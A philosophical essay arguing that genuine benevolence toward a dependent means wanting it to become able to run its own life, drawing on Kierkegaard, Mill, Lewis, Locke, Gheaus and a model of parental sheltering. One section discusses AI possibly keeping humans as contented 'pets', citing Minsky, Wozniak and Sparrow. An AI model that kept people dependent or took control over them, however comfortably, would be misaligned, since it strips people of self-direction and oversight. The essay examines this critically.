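# Autonomy-promoting care as the mark of genuine benevolence toward dependents

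## What the claim says and the words it uses

Autonomy-promoting care aims to make a dependent more able to run its own life. Many writers on parenting, teaching and foreign aid treat that aim as the difference between real care and mere upkeep. They hold that someone who cares for a dependent for the dependent's own sake will want it to outgrow the need for help. The idea seems almost obvious for a healthy child. It is less obvious when the dependent will never manage alone, or when the guardian is vastly more capable than the dependent could ever become.

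Suppose a guardian runs a large house in which forty people live from birth to death. The food is good, doctors come quickly, and nobody has come to harm in years. The guardian is patient and never cruel, but it never lets the residents learn to manage for themselves. They could learn to cook, handle money, patch a roof or settle a quarrel, but the guardian does all of this for them, so smoothly that hardly anyone thinks to ask. When visitors ask, the residents say they are happy.

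There is a fair case that this guardian is benevolent, since it takes nothing from the residents and they say their lives go well. But a guardian that simply liked having them around would behave in much the same way. The residents have never tried any other way of life, so their contentment is weak evidence about what they would choose if they had. They would also be in serious trouble within days if the guardian vanished.

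Milder versions of the house exist. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) lists features that make a place an institution, including a lack of control over day-to-day decisions, a rigid routine that ignores personal preferences, and a paternalistic approach to providing services. The list does not include cruelty or bad food. Even a group home for five to eight people or an individual home can be an institution.

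The claim is that a guardian who is genuinely benevolent toward a dependent wants that dependent to become able to live without the guardian. The test is what the guardian wants, so a devoted teacher passes even if the pupil learns nothing, and a neglectful parent does not pass just because the children learned to cook when nobody fed them. The claim also concerns ability rather than actual independence, so parents can be benevolent even if their grown son, who can cook, still comes to dinner every Sunday. A guardian who provides a comfortable home but does not want the dependent to become able to leave it fails the test.

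### Dependents, guardians and benevolence

A *dependent* is a being whose life or welfare requires another's continued help or restraint. Infants and patients on ventilators are familiar examples of dependence on help. Dependence on restraint is easier to overlook, as when a small country receives no aid from a heavily armed neighbor but may still owe its safety to that neighbor's decision not to invade.

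A *guardian* is whoever holds power over a dependent and is supposed to use it for the dependent's good. "Supposed to" describes the role, not how well someone performs it, so a guardian who steals from a ward is still a guardian, though a bad one. The term includes parents, teachers and aid agencies as well as court-appointed guardians, and it would include a machine with the same kind of power and role.

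*Benevolence* is wanting another's good for that other's own sake. A dairy farmer may keep cows in better health than many owners keep their dogs, but this isn't benevolence if the farmer does it only for the milk. Kraut, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on altruism, similarly writes that behavior is normally altruistic when its motive is a desire to benefit someone else "for that person's sake." Beneficence is a broader term. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, it covers acts as well as personal qualities, and ethical theorists extend it to nearly anything that aims at other people's good. The difference matters because outsiders can see acts but have to infer motives. Everyone agrees that the guardian of the house does its residents good, but the guardian's motive is in doubt.

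*Paternalism* is interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds that the interference is against the person's will, and gives seatbelt laws and doctors who withhold information from patients as examples. Whether paternalism wrongs someone depends partly on whose choices are interfered with. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, compare a toddler with a competent adult. Parents may usually consent to medical care for their toddler. Overriding a competent adult's decision for the adult's own sake wrongs that adult, because competent people, unlike toddlers, have a claim against such interference.

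The guardian of the house may never act paternalistically, because paternalism means interfering with a choice, and a resident who has never wanted to cook hasn't made one. So a guardian can do nothing for its dependents' autonomy without interfering with any of their wishes. A guardian can also promote autonomy by overriding a wish, as when a parent makes a protesting child go to swimming lessons.

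In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) uses *domination* in the political philosopher Philip Pettit's sense. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power to interfere with them that they cannot control, whether or not anyone uses it.

### Three senses of independence

"Able to live without the guardian" can mean three things. *Self-sufficiency* is managing without the helper. *Self-direction* is forming one's own judgement about how to live and acting on it. *Control over help* is being able to steer, refuse or dismiss the helper.

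A person can lack self-sufficiency and still have self-direction and control over the help she receives. A lawyer who is paralyzed from the neck down, for example, might employ a personal assistant to get her out of bed, wash her, cook and drive. She is not self-sufficient in any of these tasks, but she still directs her own life. She chose her profession and her city, and she decides what to believe, whom to see and how late to stay up. She also controls the help, since she interviewed the assistant, gives the instructions and can hire someone else if the arrangement goes badly.

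The UN committee wrote its definition of independent living with people like her in mind. It defines independence as the freedom to choose and control, down to whether there is a tablecloth on the table, rather than only as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself. For help to count as personal assistance, the money must go to the disabled person, who controls it. That person decides who provides the service, and how, when and where, and either contracts with a provider or acts as the employer. Assistants work one to one, and the person shares them only with full and free consent. Even if someone else handles the employment paperwork, the disabled person stays at the center of the decisions.

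To some extent, the committee has just redefined the word. Many people who hope for an independent old age mean that they hope to go on climbing their own stairs. But the lawyer plainly has something that the residents of the house lack, and it can't be self-sufficiency, because neither she nor they could manage alone.

Now suppose the lawyer moves into a group home. She gets the same physical help, but the management picks the staff, shares them among the residents and puts everyone to bed at nine. She has lost control over her help. She still has her own views about how to live and can act on them in many matters, but other people control so much of her day that she has less self-direction too. She can't, for example, take an evening class that ends after nine. The two kinds of independence are therefore distinct, but for a person who needs a lot of help, self-direction depends heavily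 on control over that help.

A person can be self-sufficient but have little control over help or self-direction. A farmhand may cook, earn a living and keep house without help, yet marry, vote and worship exactly as his elder brother tells him to. A person can also have full control over the help he gets without much self-direction. For example, a rich man may be able to fire his adviser at any time, yet never form an opinion until the adviser has supplied one.

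The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, whom Bromwich and Millum quote at some length, gives a theoretical basis for separating self-direction from self-sufficiency. Writing about people with Alzheimer's disease, she locates the capacity for autonomy in the ability to lay down the principles that govern one's actions. Other people can supply the separate ability to work out the means and carry them through. The person herself needs the capacity to value, which for Jaworska is more than wanting. Someone who values a thing thinks she is right to want it and ties her self-worth to getting it, and its importance to her does not depend on her own experience of it. Jaworska argues that many people with dementia keep this capacity after they can no longer keep track of their own life story.

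Bromwich and Millum accept part of this. They hold that the capacity to value is enough to give a person the power to consent, but that a claim against paternalism requires the more demanding capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. A person could therefore have the power to consent without having that claim. If they are right, self-direction has more than one threshold, and a guardian may have good reason to take a dependent's decisions seriously well before it has reason to stop overruling them.

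The claim about benevolence requires quite different things depending on what "independence" means. If independence is self-sufficiency, the lawyer's assistant should work toward the lawyer washing and dressing alone, a goal that is no use to her. If it is control over help, the assistant mainly has to remain someone the lawyer can dismiss.

### Parity and threshold competence

*Parity* and *threshold competence* are two standards for how able the dependent must become. Parity means having abilities roughly equal to the guardian's. Threshold competence means having enough ability to manage in one's surroundings, whether or not it equals the guardian's.

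Suppose a physicist's grown daughter runs a bakery. She can't follow a page of her mother's papers and never will, but she pays her suppliers, argues with her landlord and raises her own children. The gap between them in physics is as wide as it was when the daughter was ten, yet nobody would say the mother's job as a parent is unfinished. Conversely, two hikers lost in a desert with no water may be equal in ability, but neither can manage.

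Medicine mostly uses a threshold. Bromwich and Millum describe the "four abilities" model, which is widely accepted in the United States for judging whether a patient can consent to treatment. The patient must be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what the options would mean for him or her, and reason about them. The model does not compare the patient's knowledge of the operation with the surgeon's, which may be far greater.

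The threshold for competence depends on the task, so "competent" is short for "competent to do this particular thing." Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, who has moderate dementia and has given blood for many years. He understands that a nurse will put a needle in his arm and take blood for other patients, and it seems right that he can agree to that. He has also just learned that he has leukemia, and he could join an early trial meant to find out what an experimental drug does to the human body. Medhi is convinced that the drug will cure him, and explanation doesn't change his mind. It seems reasonable that he should not make that decision alone. Bromwich and Millum use the case against the four abilities model, which they think would wrongly stop Medhi from giving blood as well.

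The threshold also depends on the surroundings. A person who gets by easily in a farming village may be unable to cope in a city where renting a room takes three online accounts and a credit history, even though their abilities are the same. Anyone with enough power over the surroundings can therefore move a dependent above or below the threshold without changing the dependent's skills.

Still, the gap between two people can matter. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a book chapter on political rule by the wise, starts from the view that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone. But taking over is plausibly justified if one person's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better, and the chapter suggests that this is arguably part of why adults may govern children. On that view, the size of the gap counts only once the dependent's own competence is low, so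 the mother's superior mind would not justify her taking charge of the baker.

### Why the question comes up about AI

All of these words originally described human relationships. They come up in discussions of AI because some of the people who built the computer industry have publicly asked whether humanity might become AI's dependent.

The best-known remark is from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Darrach (1970) quotes him in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky said that if computers came to direct a nation's economy or its nuclear defenses, people might never regain control and would survive "at their sufferance." He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." We have these words only as a reporter recorded them, and Minsky misjudged the timing of AI progress.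 In the same article, he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

The article's warnings about dependence have held up better. Darrach wrote that shutting off the computers would already disrupt American telephone and power networks, airlines and government offices at once. Minsky thought switching off a system that ran a country's whole economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

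Minsky saw becoming pets as a lucky outcome within a disaster. Forty-five years later, at a technology conference in Austin in June 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the prospect. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder 2015), published in *Fortune*, reports him saying that the thought of artificial beings in charge of everything had scared him at first but now comforted him. He put the change hundreds of years away and expected it to turn out "really good for humans." He reasoned that machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* gives a fuller account, in which he says people want to be "the family pet" and be looked after all the time. He added that he had started giving his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, on the principle of "do unto others."

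It would be unfair to treat this conference remark as a worked-out philosophy, but it recommends an arrangement almost exactly like the house with forty residents. Feeding a dog steak every night does not make it any more able to get steak for itself.

Elon Musk, whom Snyder also quotes, meant the comparison with "pet Labradors" as a warning. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that pets are unfree even when their owners are kind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed a gentler model, in which AI would care about people as a mother cares about her baby.

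Most of these writers have in mind a *superintelligence*, which Sparrow, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. By definition, people cannot reach parity with such a guardian, at least as long as they stay roughly as they are. The definition leaves open whether they can reach threshold competence, which depends on how well they can manage beside the machine.

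## The argument that real care aims to become unnecessary

The idea that a good carer tries to become unnecessary goes back at least to *Works of Love* (1847), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's book on the Christian command to love one's neighbor. In the discourse "Love Does Not Seek Its Own," he wrote that the highest thing one person can do for another is to make the other free and help him stand by himself. He described what love achieves as "to stand alone—by another's help." He credited Socrates, who taught by asking questions, with understanding this.

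The formula sounds like a contradiction. Kierkegaard answers that the helper has to stay hidden, presumably because someone whose benefactor keeps reminding him of the help isn't really standing alone. Elsewhere he argued that only an omnipotent being could make another fully independent. But his "standing alone" is closer to self-direction than to self-sufficiency, because he didn't think anyone could do without other people. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, stress that he saw the need to love and be loved as part of human nature, and the pose of needing nobody as self-deception. He objected to unhealthy dependence, in which one person becomes a kind of god to another.

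A year later the English philosopher John Stuart Mill reached a similar rule by thinking about poor relief. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) he contrasted a theory of "dependence and protection," in which other people regulate the affairs of the poor, with one of "self-dependence." He thought that receiving help mostly does people good, but that coming to rely on it mostly does them harm. So he proposed judging every plan of philanthropy by whether it gives people a better chance of succeeding by their own labor, skill and prudence, or takes the place of those things. But he didn't think less help was always better, because people with no hope of success also stop trying, and for them help is "a tonic, not a sedative."

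Mill's test applies to plans, not motives. He approved of the English Poor Law of 1834, which he took to guarantee subsistence while keeping life on relief less attractive than a self-supporting laborer's. Someone who wanted the poor to thrive could support that rule, but so could a taxpayer who only wanted lower taxes.

The American philosopher John Dewey wrote that the only way to make others happy without harming them is to free their powers and engage them in activities that enlarge the meaning of life. He charged that anyone who tries another way is indulging himself while appearing virtuous. In *External Assistance to Autonomy*, Ellerman (2025) presents this charge and Mill's test as two warnings that kind help can undercut people's efforts as surely as bossy help overrides them.

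According to Ellerman, the Pullman Strike of 1894 and an essay about it by the Chicago reformer Jane Addams prompted Dewey's thinking. George Pullman, who manufactured railway cars, had built his workers a model town with what he took to be all the necessities of life. Addams compared him to King Lear because he defined the workers' needs by his own wishes and overlooked their need for autonomy. The town was much like the house with forty residents, but Pullman's workers went on strike.

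### Mothers, Mrs Fidget and a definition of caring

Twentieth-century writers applied the idea to the family. In *The Art of Loving* (1956), the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued that a mother who loves her child must want the child to separate from her and help it do so, not just tolerate the separation, because she cares about the child's growth. Fromm was not very impressed by love for a baby, since most mothers manage it and less admirable motives can produce the same behavior. A mother may see the infant as part of herself, enjoy having someone completely in her power, or find meaning in having created a life. He thought the real test of her love came when the child started to leave. These are a clinician's generalizations about what he called ideal types, and they reflect the 1950s in assigning the whole problem to women. But his observation about infants applies to parents of either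 sex.

*The Four Loves* (Lewis, 1960) illustrates the argument with a character who does the opposite. Mrs Fidget lives for her family, as all her neighbors say. She does all the washing, badly, although the family can afford a laundry and beg her to use one. She cooks hot meals in midsummer even though they tell her they prefer cold ones. When anyone goes out late, she waits up until two or three in the morning to welcome them home, so they mostly stop going out. She won't let the doctor discuss her "delicate" daughter's health with the daughter. After Mrs Fidget dies, her husband begins to laugh again and the daughter goes dancing all night.

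Lewis bases his diagnosis on a distinction between Gift-love, like that of a man who saves for a family future he won't live to see, and Need-love, like that of a frightened child running to its mother. Mrs Fidget has Gift-love, but she needs to give and therefore needs to be needed. Lewis thinks giving should aim to make itself unnecessary, as when we feed children so that they will soon be able to feed themselves. A giver should work toward what he calls "abdication," and the reward should be the hour when he can say that the others no longer need him. A giver who can't accept this will either keep people needy or invent needs for them.

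In *On Caring*, the philosopher Milton Mayeroff (1971) defines caring for a person as helping that person grow. He distinguishes this from wishing someone well and from "comforting and maintaining." A person grows partly by becoming more self-determining, which includes choosing values grounded in his or her own experience. The carer follows the direction this growth takes rather than imposing one.

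These six writers are not all independent of one another. Mayeroff acknowledges a special debt to both Dewey and Fromm, and Kierkegaard and Lewis wrote as Christians about love modeled on God's. Still, their starting points differ enough that it is worth writing out one argument that covers them all.

### The argument in six steps

1. A benevolent guardian wants the dependent's good for the dependent's own sake.
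2. Being able to run its own life is part of the dependent's good.
3. Anyone who wants another's good wants each part of that good that the other can have.
4. So a benevolent guardian wants the dependent to become able to run its own life, as far as it can.
5. Being needed is a benefit to the guardian, and a guardian who wants the dependent's good for the dependent's own sake won't hold the dependent back to keep that benefit.
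6. So a benevolent guardian wants the dependent to become able to run its own life even if the guardian will then no longer be needed.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, 2, 3 or 5.

Step 1 is close to a definition, but Lewis adds that maternal instinct desires only the good that the mother herself can give. A higher love desires the child's good "from whatever source that good comes." Mrs Fidget may sincerely want her daughter to be healthy, but only if her own tonic wine is what makes her so. One can object that step 1 describes few real guardians, since most people's motives are as mixed as hers. The argument would then describe an ideal that actual parents and teachers only approach.

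Most of the dispute is about step 2. Dewey gives the strongest version of it. He thought a person's good consists in activity that grows in meaning for that person, so nobody else can provide it for them. Kierkegaard and Mayeroff also give versions of this step, treating freedom or self-determination as the main thing one person can help another achieve.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and contentment are good in themselves, will deny it. On this view the ability to run one's life is worth having only when it makes one happier. If the forty residents are as content as they say, the hedonist sees nothing missing from the house. Lewis's story doesn't help against the hedonist, who can condemn Mrs Fidget as easily as Dewey can, because she makes everybody miserable and her family plead with her to stop. To test step 2 we would need a Mrs Fidget whose family love the hot lunches and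 never want to go out.

Mill offers a fallback argument that even a hedonist can accept. People who rely on help lose the habit of effort, and they suffer when the help fails or turns out to be the wrong kind, so a hedonist guardian has a reason to teach the residents to cook. But that reason is only as strong as the risk. If the guardian will certainly never fail and the residents will certainly stay content, the only argument left is that autonomy is good in itself. Many people do feel that something is wrong with the house even then. No one can prove to a hedonist that they are right, and Dewey assumes it more than he proves it.

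None of the six authors defends step 3, which looks harmless but matters in two kinds of case. In the first, parts of a person's good conflict, as when a teenager can only learn to drive by risking a crash. Step 3 implies that a benevolent parent wants the teenager both to be able to drive and to stay alive, but it doesn't settle how to trade one against the other. The conclusion is therefore weaker than Lewis's language of duty suggests, because a guardian can want a dependent's autonomy but decide that safety matters more for now without violating that conclusion. In the second, the dependent can never have the good in question. The words "that the other can have" allow for this, although the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay objects to treating independence as the goal of care at all.

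Step 5 comes from Fromm and Lewis, who object to keeping someone needy but don't condemn everyone who likes to be needed. Lewis refuses to call Need-love mere selfishness, and he thinks that a person who never feels it is usually a cold egoist. Mayeroff even includes feeling needed in his description of a caring father. A critic could still argue that the dependent also benefits when the guardian is needed. A grown daughter may be glad that there is one person she still turns to. The relationship is then part of her good as well, and her mother has no reason to want her to stop needing her entirely.

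The argument also supports a weaker claim than the slogan, namely that a benevolent guardian accepts becoming unnecessary if the dependent's autonomy requires it. Often it doesn't, as with the paralyzed lawyer, who runs her own life with an assistant's help. Lewis can speak of making ourselves superfluous because his examples are healthy children and university students, who mostly stop needing the helper as they become able to run their own lives.

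### A definition or a sign

Mayeroff would say that a guardian who does nothing for a dependent's autonomy doesn't care for the dependent, in his sense of the word. This is the *constitutive reading* of the claim, on which promoting autonomy is part of what benevolence toward a dependent is. On the more modest *evidential reading*, promoting autonomy is a sign of benevolence, as a fever is a sign of infection, so a guardian could be benevolent without promoting autonomy or promote it without being benevolent.

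Within a page or so, Fromm says both that wanting the child's separation is the very essence of motherly love and that willingness to bear separation is its test.

The constitutive reading depends on step 2, the claim that autonomy is part of every dependent's good. If that claim is true, a guardian who is indifferent to autonomy is indifferent to part of the dependent's good, and so isn't fully benevolent. If the hedonist is right, the reading fails. Mayeroff's definition of caring can't settle the question, because he offers it as the most significant sense of the word, not the only one. A nurse who keeps a dying man comfortable for his last two days does a good deal of comforting and maintaining. One can stretch "growth" to cover those two days or say that she isn't caring in Mayeroff's sense, but neither choice shows that she lacks benevolence.

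The evidential reading can hold even if the hedonist is right, because it requires only that benevolent guardians promote autonomy more often than other guardians do, for whatever reason. The more often they do so relative to other guardians, the stronger the evidence that a guardian who promotes autonomy is benevolent. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the exact relationship.

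Take a guardian about whom we know nothing, and give it a probability of 0.5 of being benevolent. Suppose that 90% of benevolent guardians visibly promote their dependents' autonomy, and that 30% of the others do so too, perhaps because dependents are expensive to keep. (These numbers are invented to show how the rule works.) If we see this guardian promoting autonomy, then

P(benevolent | promotes) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

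If we look and don't see it, then

P(benevolent | does not promote) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

Suppose there are 200 guardians, half of them benevolent. Ninety of the benevolent ones promote autonomy and so do 30 of the others, so 90 of the 120 promoters are benevolent. Of the 80 who don't promote it, only 10 are benevolent. With these numbers, we learn more when a guardian doesn't promote autonomy than when one does. Not promoting it moves the odds of benevolence from even to 7 to 1 against, while promoting it moves them only to 3 to 1 in favor.

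The result also depends on our starting probability. If we had good reason to distrust the guardian and started at 0.1, seeing it promote autonomy would raise the probability only to 0.25.

Now suppose that guardians who aren't benevolent learn what observers are looking for, and 80% of them imitate it. Seeing the behavior then raises the probability that a guardian is benevolent only from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53. Not seeing it lowers the probability to about 0.33. A sign that everyone can fake is therefore very weak evidence of benevolence, although its absence is still a reason for suspicion.

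Kierkegaard's hidden helper raises the opposite problem. If half of the benevolent guardians who promote autonomy do it too discreetly to be noticed, observers will see it in only 45% of benevolent guardians. With the rate for other guardians back at 30%, the probability that a guardian is benevolent is 0.60 if observers see autonomy being promoted and 0.44 if they don't, both fairly close to the initial 0.50.

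If nobody can promote the dependent's autonomy, even a benevolent guardian won't do it. Seeing no such effort therefore tells observers nothing about whether the guardian is benevolent, and the probability of benevolence stays at 0.5.

| Assumption | Benevolent guardians seen promoting autonomy | Others seen promoting it | Probability of benevolence if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
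| Starting case | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Others imitate | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Half of benevolent help is hidden | 45% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Nobody can promote autonomy | 0% | 0% | Does not arise | 0.5 |

Fromm's remark about infants fits this framework well. Loving and possessive mothers both dote on a newborn, so doting on a newborn is weak evidence of love. They begin to act differently when the child wants to leave, so Fromm puts the test there. Sacrifice is weak evidence too, as Mrs Fidget shows. Watts, in *Love's Telos*, finds the same suspicion in Kierkegaard, who holds that a parent can give up a great deal for a child and still love selfishly if the love expresses only the parent's natural inclinations. Such a lover means to give himself to the other person but ends up absorbing that person into himself.

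Another of Lewis's characters, Dr Quartz, shows how late the revealing moment can come. He is a superb university teacher, devoted to his students, who keep visiting him in the evenings after they have finished their studies and have famous discussions with him. One evening a former student disagrees with him and defends the disagreement rather well. After that, Dr Quartz is always "engaged" when the student knocks. Anyone who had watched him teach would have been right to think he was promoting autonomy with great success, but he couldn't stand the independence he had helped produce.

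### Does aiming at another's good encroach on them?

Some philosophers object to step 1. David Velleman argues that someone whose love was a bundle of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare." Stern and Watts, who quote the remark, explain that Velleman follows Kant and models love on respect. To love someone is to appreciate the person's value, which doesn't aim at any result. Kyla Ebels-Duggan makes a related objection to what she calls the Benefactor View, on which love is a concern for the beloved's well-being. Her example is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who takes parents' love for infants as the model of love in general. An infant has no career or religion for its parents to disagree with, so the model makes it easy to overlook how intrusive the same concern would be toward an adult.

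Both of them are discussing love, while step 1 is about benevolence, which is by definition a desire for another's good. But the worry also applies to benevolence, because a guardian who aims at a dependent's autonomy still has an aim for the dependent. A father might decide that his 25-year-old daughter must learn to be independent, and so make her leave the family home, where she was paying her share and living exactly as she liked. He is ready to give up his role, as Lewis asks, but he is also imposing his own idea of a good life on a woman who already had one.

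Stern and Watts reply that love can aim at a person's good without encroaching, and they draw on Kierkegaard to show how. He saw two dangers in any close relationship. I may try to be God for you, or I may treat you as God for me. His remedy is to make God the "middle term" between us. If we both stand before God as equals, and equally needy, then neither of us has absolute value for the other or the standing to run the other's life. A loving person therefore avoids letting others depend on him in ways that will stop them flourishing, and avoids pandering to their selfishness. Kierkegaard wants to help the other person love God, but he does not say what that love should involve. Stern and Watts think he leaves this out deliberately, because it is for the other person to work out.

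Because that answer won't satisfy a reader who doesn't believe in God, Stern and Watts add a secular version from Knud Ejler Løgstrup, a twentieth-century Danish thinker and fierce critic of Kierkegaard. Løgstrup held that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of that person's life in our hands, so we have power over each other and must use it for the other's good. Often that good is obvious. Someone who finds a stranger having a heart attack can call for help without first asking about his philosophy of life. But Løgstrup says we hold only the other person's well-being in our hands, not their will, so we may not take away their independence, even for their own sake. When people disagree about what is good, the helper should talk it over, accept that he may be wrong, and leave the other person free to comply or not.

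This seems to me more than a carer strictly needs in an emergency, but it is a good answer in the father's case. He can want his daughter to be able to live alone, tell her so, and offer to help with a deposit, but he can't make her go. The six steps still hold with this limit on the means, since they concern what a benevolent guardian wants and never permitted every way of getting it. The answer also gives Velleman much of what he wanted, because concern for someone's good that doesn't override their will already includes a lot of respect.

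Løgstrup's limit is easiest to apply between adults, who come to each other with wills already formed. The guardian of the house has raised the residents from birth, so it has shaped much of what they want. If they turn down cooking lessons and the guardian respects their refusal, it may still be deferring to preferences it helped to produce.

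## How parents balance protection and learning

No parent can follow Løgstrup's rule with a two-year-old who won't hold hands beside a busy road. Parents override their children's wishes many times a day, and few people object. The usual defense is that this power is temporary and that parents use the time to teach the child to manage without it.

### Why parental power runs out

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic version of this defense in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Robert Filmer and other royalists had derived a king's absolute authority from a father's authority over his children, so Locke set out to show that a father's authority is limited. He pointed out that the mother has an equal claim to it. In chapter 6 he argued that the power comes from a duty to preserve, nourish and educate children while they can't look after themselves, so it passes from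 a father who abandons his child to a foster father who takes over that duty. Later in the book, Locke wrote that parents govern "for the children's good, till they come to the use of reason." He compared the child's subjection to swaddling clothes, which loosen with age and finally drop off.

For Locke, a son becomes free of his father's authority once he can understand the law he has to live under, which English law presumed he could do at 21. From then on father and son are equally free, like a tutor and a former pupil, even if the tutor still knows far more. Locke accepted that some people never reach this point and stay under their parents' government for life, so their parents' power over them can't be defended as temporary.

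In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that must be kept in trust for them until they are old enough to use them. A two-month-old can't walk, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate a right that the baby will want to use later. Parents can similarly close off choices about work or religion before the child is old enough to make them. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. An education that prepares a child only for Amish farm life makes other lives hard to enter, and Feinberg wanted children to reach adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible. He recognized that parents also help form the adult who will make these choices, but he argued that children help form themselves from early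 on, and do so more as they grow.

Claudia Mills replied to Feinberg in a 2003 article that nobody can keep all of a child's options open, and that trying to may not be good for the child. A girl who might become a concert violinist has to practice for hours a day from an early age, and she can't spend those hours on gymnastics. A boy whose parents take him to a different place of worship every week learns something about many religions but never finds out what it is like to grow up in one. This criticism works well against the view that parents should keep as many options open as possible, but less well against a threshold version, in which parents only have to raise a child who can judge the life they gave her and leave it if she wants to.

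Parents meet these conflicts in small, daily decisions. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), the philosopher Sara Ruddick held that children demand that whoever mothers them, man or woman, keep them alive and foster their growth. The mother's social group also expects her to raise someone it can accept. In one of Ruddick's examples, a child wants to walk to the store alone, and the mother has to decide whether to worry about the child's safety or applaud the child's wish to look after herself. Acceptability can also conflict with growth, for instance in a community that approves only of obedient daughters, and Ruddick offers no formula for resolving either kind of conflict.

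The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas took the parent of a newborn as the model for all responsibility. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he compared parents with statesmen, since both are responsible, without a break, for every side of the lives in their care. But upbringing has a definite goal, an adult who can take on responsibilities of her own, and the parent's responsibility ends when the child gets there. A statesman's responsibility has no such built-in end, so even Jonas, who based his ethics on parenthood, didn't think that all good care works toward a point where it stops.

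### Why a time limit doesn't make the power safe

Children live under someone else's power for about eighteen years. The philosopher Anca Gheaus (2020) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents unavoidably dominate their children, and that societies should minimize this domination. She draws on republicanism, a political theory that objects to domination even when the powerful person behaves well.

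By Pettit's definition, parents dominate their toddlers, because toddlers don't control their parents. Gheaus thinks this definition doesn't suit children, who aren't yet entitled to control the adults who raise them. She uses another, by which power is domination when nothing ties it to the interests of the person subject to it. Parents dominate their children by this definition too, because the law lets them set back a child's interests with impunity. In many places they can refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child. They can also forbid a friendship, fire a nanny the child loves, or move the family away from everyone she knows.

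Gheaus thinks that using better laws to remove the domination would do children more harm than good. Someone who shares a home with a child makes countless decisions about food, bedtime and play, many of them with no time to think, and nobody could check them all. Children also need intimacy with the people who raise them, and a close relationship involves give and take. A father will sometimes pick the outing he prefers, even though another one would do his daughter more good. If officials watched for every such lapse, or if he constantly watched himself, the closeness would suffer. Children are therefore better off with adults who hold some dominating power over them, although they don't benefit when those adults abuse it.

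Gheaus's main remedy is to end parents' general right to exclude other carers. She suggests compulsory early day care for all children, and a secular form of godparenting in which every child has lasting relationships with adults outside the home. Parents could still keep people away for the child's own sake, for example when a baby needs a regular feeding rhythm. But a child whose care at home went badly would have another adult to turn to, which would give her a little control over the help she gets long before she was self-sufficient.

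It's debatable whether the gain is worth the privacy families would lose, and Gheaus concedes that the republican in her argument would sacrifice some of a child's other interests for it. Her diagnosis is harder to dismiss, and it applies to loving parents as much as to bad ones. She also holds that children have an interest in getting the means to become autonomous and in making the decisions they are already mature enough to make. So even a parent with perfect motives has reason to accept outside checks and to hand over decisions as the child becomes ready for them.

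### A model of sheltering and learning

None of these writers says how much protection is too much. In *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (2007, final version 2008), the economists Lizzeri and Siniscalchi model mathematically how much a parent should protect a child. The parent in the model cares only about the child's welfare, so any sheltering that is optimal in the model is benevolent.

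In the model, a child faces the same kind of task in every period of life, but a parent can help in only some of them. Suppose a girl has to set aside money for her school lunches. They cost $50 in an average month, but she believes they cost $40. Her mother knows the right figure and can quietly pay part of the bill. If her mother pays $6, the girl sees a bill of $44 and is only $4 short. That is easier on her than being $10 short, but it also teaches her that lunches cost about $44. The model's key assumption is that the child sees only the combined result of the task and the parent's correction, and can't tell them apart.

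Lizzeri and Siniscalchi compare several policies. Under "Letting Go," the mother pays nothing, so the girl bears the whole loss and gets undistorted information. Under "Full Sheltering," which they also call "The Italian Mom," the mother pays the whole $10, so the girl never runs short and every month confirms her mistaken belief. Under "The Boot Camp," the mother makes mistakes look worse than they are. If the girl clings to her first guess, she will adjust her belief only part of the way toward each new bill, so the mother would exaggerate the bill enough to bring that belief to $50.

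The best policy is partial sheltering. The mother should always correct some share of the error, but never all of it, and the share falls when the future matters more or when the child will spend more periods alone. Spreading the error over time reduces the total loss because losses in the model grow with the square of the error. Being $10 short once is a loss of 100 units, while being $5 short twice is a loss of 50. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi also checked a two-period version numerically and found that partial sheltering was best for a wide range of other ways of measuring losses.

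In their simulations, a child lives 100 periods, with a parent present for the first 20. A parent who gives the future less weight shelters the child a great deal at first and eventually eases off, which fits the common picture of parents gradually letting go. A parent who gives the future more weight shelters the child little at first and more later. Early experience changes a child's beliefs the most, so early protection prevents the most learning.

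This depends on what the model leaves out. In the model, the mother can't tell her daughter what lunches cost or go through the bills with her, and the girl never suspects that anyone is helping her. A real parent can often do better by explaining, or by giving the temporary support that teachers call scaffolding. But some lessons, such as how it feels to run out of money, are hard to teach in words, and for those the trade-off remains.

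### A simplified version

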